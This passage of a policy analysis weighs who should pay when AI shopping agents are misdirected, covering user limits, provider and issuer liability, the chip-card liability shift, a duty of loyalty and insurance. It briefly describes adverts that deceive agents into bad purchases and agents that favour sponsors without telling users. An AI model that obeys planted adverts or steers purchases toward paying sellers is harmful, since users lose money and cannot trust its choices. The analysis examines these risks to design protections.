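Several industry groups would likewise mostly keep existing law and improve the evidence of what users authorised. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) argues that existing law can already allocate liability but that proof of delegated authority is missing. GLEIF promotes an identity system that could provide such proof. The fintech coalition CFES also considers existing payment law largely workable and wants the industry to fill the gaps. Meta, which has its own shopping assistant, joined CFES to present the paper, according to FS Vector's *Agentic Payments*.

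Some banks' terms are harsher on users. Wells Fargo now tells customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

The main objection is that users cannot turn everything they care about into a limit, so dishonest sellers would offer bad speakers for $95. Users may also misunderstand the limits they approve. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that payments specialists raised this worry at a June meeting and thought providers might respond with standard preset instructions, which would make agents less useful.

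Supporters of the rule can reply that it reduces moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. A user who always gets a refund has little reason to set a sensible limit or choose a reliable agent. But if she bore the first $25 of each loss, she would have a reason to be careful without having to pay for the whole speaker. Moral hazard affects providers too, because a provider that never pays has less reason to spend $200,000 on precautions, and it has far more control over the agent than the user does.

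### The provider pays by default

Under this rule, the provider would reimburse the user for misdirection even if the provider had been careful, and could then try to recover the money from the advertiser. Vaughn reports that in a survey of 2,000 US and UK shoppers by the fraud prevention company Riskified, 50.8% already expected AI platforms, not retailers, to be liable when agents go wrong. A much smaller share of the merchants in the UK survey described earlier took that view.

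Providers can fairly object that they did not write the advert and cannot block every attack. If they had to pay for every successful attack, they might let agents buy only from a few large shops, or make them ask for approval so often that they became useless. But the cost might be modest. In the invented example, the remaining $180,000 comes to 1.8 cents per purchase, which the provider could add to its price.

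False claims are a more serious problem. Someone who regrets buying a speaker could blame an advert, and an honest user may not know whether one was involved. Outcome A is easy to check if there is a record of the $100 limit. In outcome B, an investigator would need the provider's log of what the agent read. If the provider did not keep that log, a court could presume misdirection, since the user cannot produce it. Making users return the goods would also remove much of the reward for lying.

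The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) describes another way to settle such disputes, proposed by one participant at the bankers' 2025 meeting discussed earlier. It would work like the American system for credit reports, in which companies must investigate entries that consumers challenge. Users could ask for the data behind an agent's decision. The association warns that this process can be slow. It might also cost more than a $95 speaker is worth.

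Small providers would struggle most. Another participant suggested that states license AI providers and require surety bonds, which would pay users if a provider could not. Others worried about the burden on start-ups. The association notes that getting the comparable licences for money transmitters in 49 states can cost more than $1 million and take two years.

Some participants thought regulators should consider exempting small companies. If the exemption covered liability, their users would bear the losses, probably without realising it when they chose the agent. A better rule would base the required bond on the number and size of purchases, so that a start-up whose agent buys groceries needs a much smaller bond than one whose agent books $5,000 holidays.

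The association also reports doubts that shifting liability would lead companies to behave well. It concludes that those best placed to reduce the risks must do so. Its members are banks, which would benefit if that duty fell on AI companies.

### The issuer refunds first

The user could instead get her money back from her card issuer, which would then recover it from whoever was responsible. She would not need to know whether the advert, the model or the shop was at fault. The closest precedent is the UK's rules on scam bank transfers, under which the sending and receiving payment companies share the cost.

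Freshfields warns that a similar rule for AI agents could expose payment companies to large losses, because agents can authorise many payments very quickly. It suggests that these companies share the risk with agent developers by contract.

The history of payment cards is a good argument for refunds. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 limits on consumers' liability with giving Americans the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to debit cards. Card networks later promised that cardholders would pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, also to encourage people to use cards.

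But an issuer can do little to prevent misdirection, because it usually sees the payment but not the user's instruction. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable feared that regulators would put the whole burden on financial companies, because regulators can reach them, while technology companies escaped it. The argument is a good one, although banks have an obvious interest in it. If the issuer paid and could not recover the money, the provider would have no more reason to improve its agent than it has now.

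The issuer therefore needs a right to recover from the provider. Card networks might be able to create one without new legislation. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Visa already requires companies that let users order through AI agents to register, verify users' instructions, enforce limits and keep records. Visa could also require these companies to reimburse issuers for misdirected purchases.

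Such a rule would cover only Visa payments. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower costs may pay through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency. These systems may not offer the same protection. Legislation could cover every payment method, but it would take longer. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* expects the UK Treasury to indicate its direction on payments by agents by the end of 2026, and the financial regulator to publish policy statements in 2027 or 2028.

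### What happened when card networks shifted liability

Liability could also fall on whichever company failed to adopt an agreed safeguard. Wagman cites the American card industry's move to chip cards as a precedent. A chip creates a new code for each payment, so it is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe.

In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that losses from fraud on chip cards would move from issuers to shops that had not installed chip terminals. The change took effect in October 2015. If both the issuer and the shop had adopted chips, or neither had, the issuer still paid.

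Chip use then rose quickly. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that chips were used in less than 5% of in-person card transactions in 2015. In 2022, they were used in nearly 90% of in-person transactions on credit and ordinary debit cards. The liability rule was probably a major reason, though chip cards were spreading worldwide anyway.

The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa reported a 76% fall in counterfeit fraud at shops that accepted chips, according to Commerce Bank's *EMV cards are resulting in a 76 percent drop in card-present fraud*. Visa helped introduce the rule, and its figure leaves out shops that did not accept chips.

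Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, estimated debit card fraud at all shops. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but rose to $9.10 in 2021. On networks that traditionally use a PIN, it rose from $3.20 to $4.40 and then fell to $1.70.

Criminals could still copy a card's magnetic stripe onto one whose chip they had damaged, so that the terminal read the stripe instead. They could also use stolen cards, because many American payments required no PIN. Fraud with lost or stolen cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks nearly tripled, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000.

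In many countries other than the United States, fraud moved online after chip cards arrived. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found only a gradual increase in online fraud there, perhaps because in-person fraud was still easy. American online merchants can usually pass liability to the card issuer by using an extra identity check called 3D Secure, but relatively few have adopted it, which shows that a liability rule does not always make companies adopt a safeguard.

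Shops bore much of the cost at first. The Kansas City Fed found that shops' loss rate on in-person payments authorised by signature rose sixfold after the shift. Cardholders' losses also rose, though their legal protection had not changed, and Hayashi could not establish why.

For web agents, the agreed safeguard could be a signed mandate. If an agent exceeded its user's limit, a provider or merchant that did not support mandates would pay for the loss. This rule would probably help in outcome A, but it would give attackers more reason to use the method in outcome B, much as card criminals exploited the magnetic stripe.

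The chip rule divided losses between issuers and merchants because the law already protected most cardholders. The user of a misdirected agent has no such protection, so she might still bear the remaining losses even after every company had adopted mandates. A similar rule for agents would therefore need to make someone other than the user pay by default.

EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, has a task force on payments by agents. But Suresh, who leads work on shopping by agents at the payment processor Worldpay, says it is still largely undecided how merchants, issuers and agent platforms should divide losses in disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud.

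### What would a duty of loyalty add?

A provider has a conflict of interest if it earns money from the adverts its agent reads or the products its agent buys. Human agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes from merely being helpful. Its examples include the shopping service Daydream, which takes a 20% commission. An agent that finds the user a decent speaker might still be disloyal if it rejected a better one that paid its provider less.

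According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), conversational AI currently owes users no such duty, so it could favour an advertiser without telling them. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted such a duty (*Loyal Agent Evals*, 2026).

A brief from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, proposes a duty of loyalty for both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent. They would have to act in the user's best interests within the task, without undisclosed conflicts. The AI AGENT Act would also impose a duty of loyalty and restrict how providers make money from users' data, according to a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). A narrower House bill would require chatbots and AI search engines to disclose when payments influence their answers, according to Representative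 Seth Magaziner's office.

A duty of loyalty would do little about ordinary misdirection. If a stranger's advert deceives the agent in outcome B, the provider may have been careless, but it has not been disloyal to the user. The duty would matter if the provider sold the advertising space or took a commission on the speaker. In ordinary agency law, a disloyal agent generally has to give up a secret commission even if the principal cannot prove a loss. That would help the user, because it is hard to prove that an advert changed the agent's choice. The duty would also cover paid recommendations that are too subtle to count as misdirection.

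Disclosure may not be enough, especially if the agent buys the speaker without showing the user anything. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable largely dismissed disclosure because people do not read or understand it. One participant at the bankers' meeting proposed banning payments from merchants to steer an agent's purchases, modelled on the American ban on kickbacks in home sales. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than a general duty, but it would not cover a provider that favoured its own products.

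The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) objects that duties of this kind could disrupt online businesses that depend on advertising, and that persuasion may be hard to distinguish from improper interference with an agent. The provider of a free agent does need income. It could still show users labelled adverts without letting payments affect what the agent buys, but it would probably earn less.

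Some evidence suggests that models can set sponsorship aside. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short instruction from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations from all 12 models it tested, although harmful sponsored products remained a concern. Users should not have to know the right instruction, and a provider could give it by default. Greenwood tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, with an explicit contract of loyalty, and it behaved as the contract required in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. Only two of the scenarios tested whether payments from sellers influenced it, so the result provides little evidence about advertising.

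Greenwood suggests that providers could offer loyalty voluntarily, perhaps as a premium service. Users of free agents would then have less protection. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes plans for a label that would identify loyal agents. Participants in discussions about the plans disagreed on whether loyalty means avoiding harm or actively advancing the user's interests. Consumer Reports might run the certification itself, so it too has a stake in the idea.

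### Can providers insure against misdirection?

Insurance could make a default rule affordable for small providers, but EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers* reports that insurers do not yet know whether an agent's bad purchases fall under commercial liability, cyber or fraud cover, or need new policies. Wagman argues that clear rules would help, because insurers can price a risk once they know who bears it. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable suggested requiring insurance or a deposit for high-value purchases and relying on transparency for small ones.

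Misdirection is awkward to insure because one advert can deceive every copy of an agent. Suppose a small provider's agent makes an average of 100 misdirected purchases a year, each costing $120. If they are spread evenly, the insurer pays $12,000 a year. If there are none for 99 years and then 10,000 in a single week of the hundredth, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $1.2 million for that week. Several providers may also use the same model, so the insurer cannot assume that their losses will come at different times.

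The insurer could charge more, require spending limits and good logs, or cap what it pays for any one advert. A cap would keep premiums down, but the provider would have to pay any losses above it, and a small provider might go bankrupt before its users got their money back.
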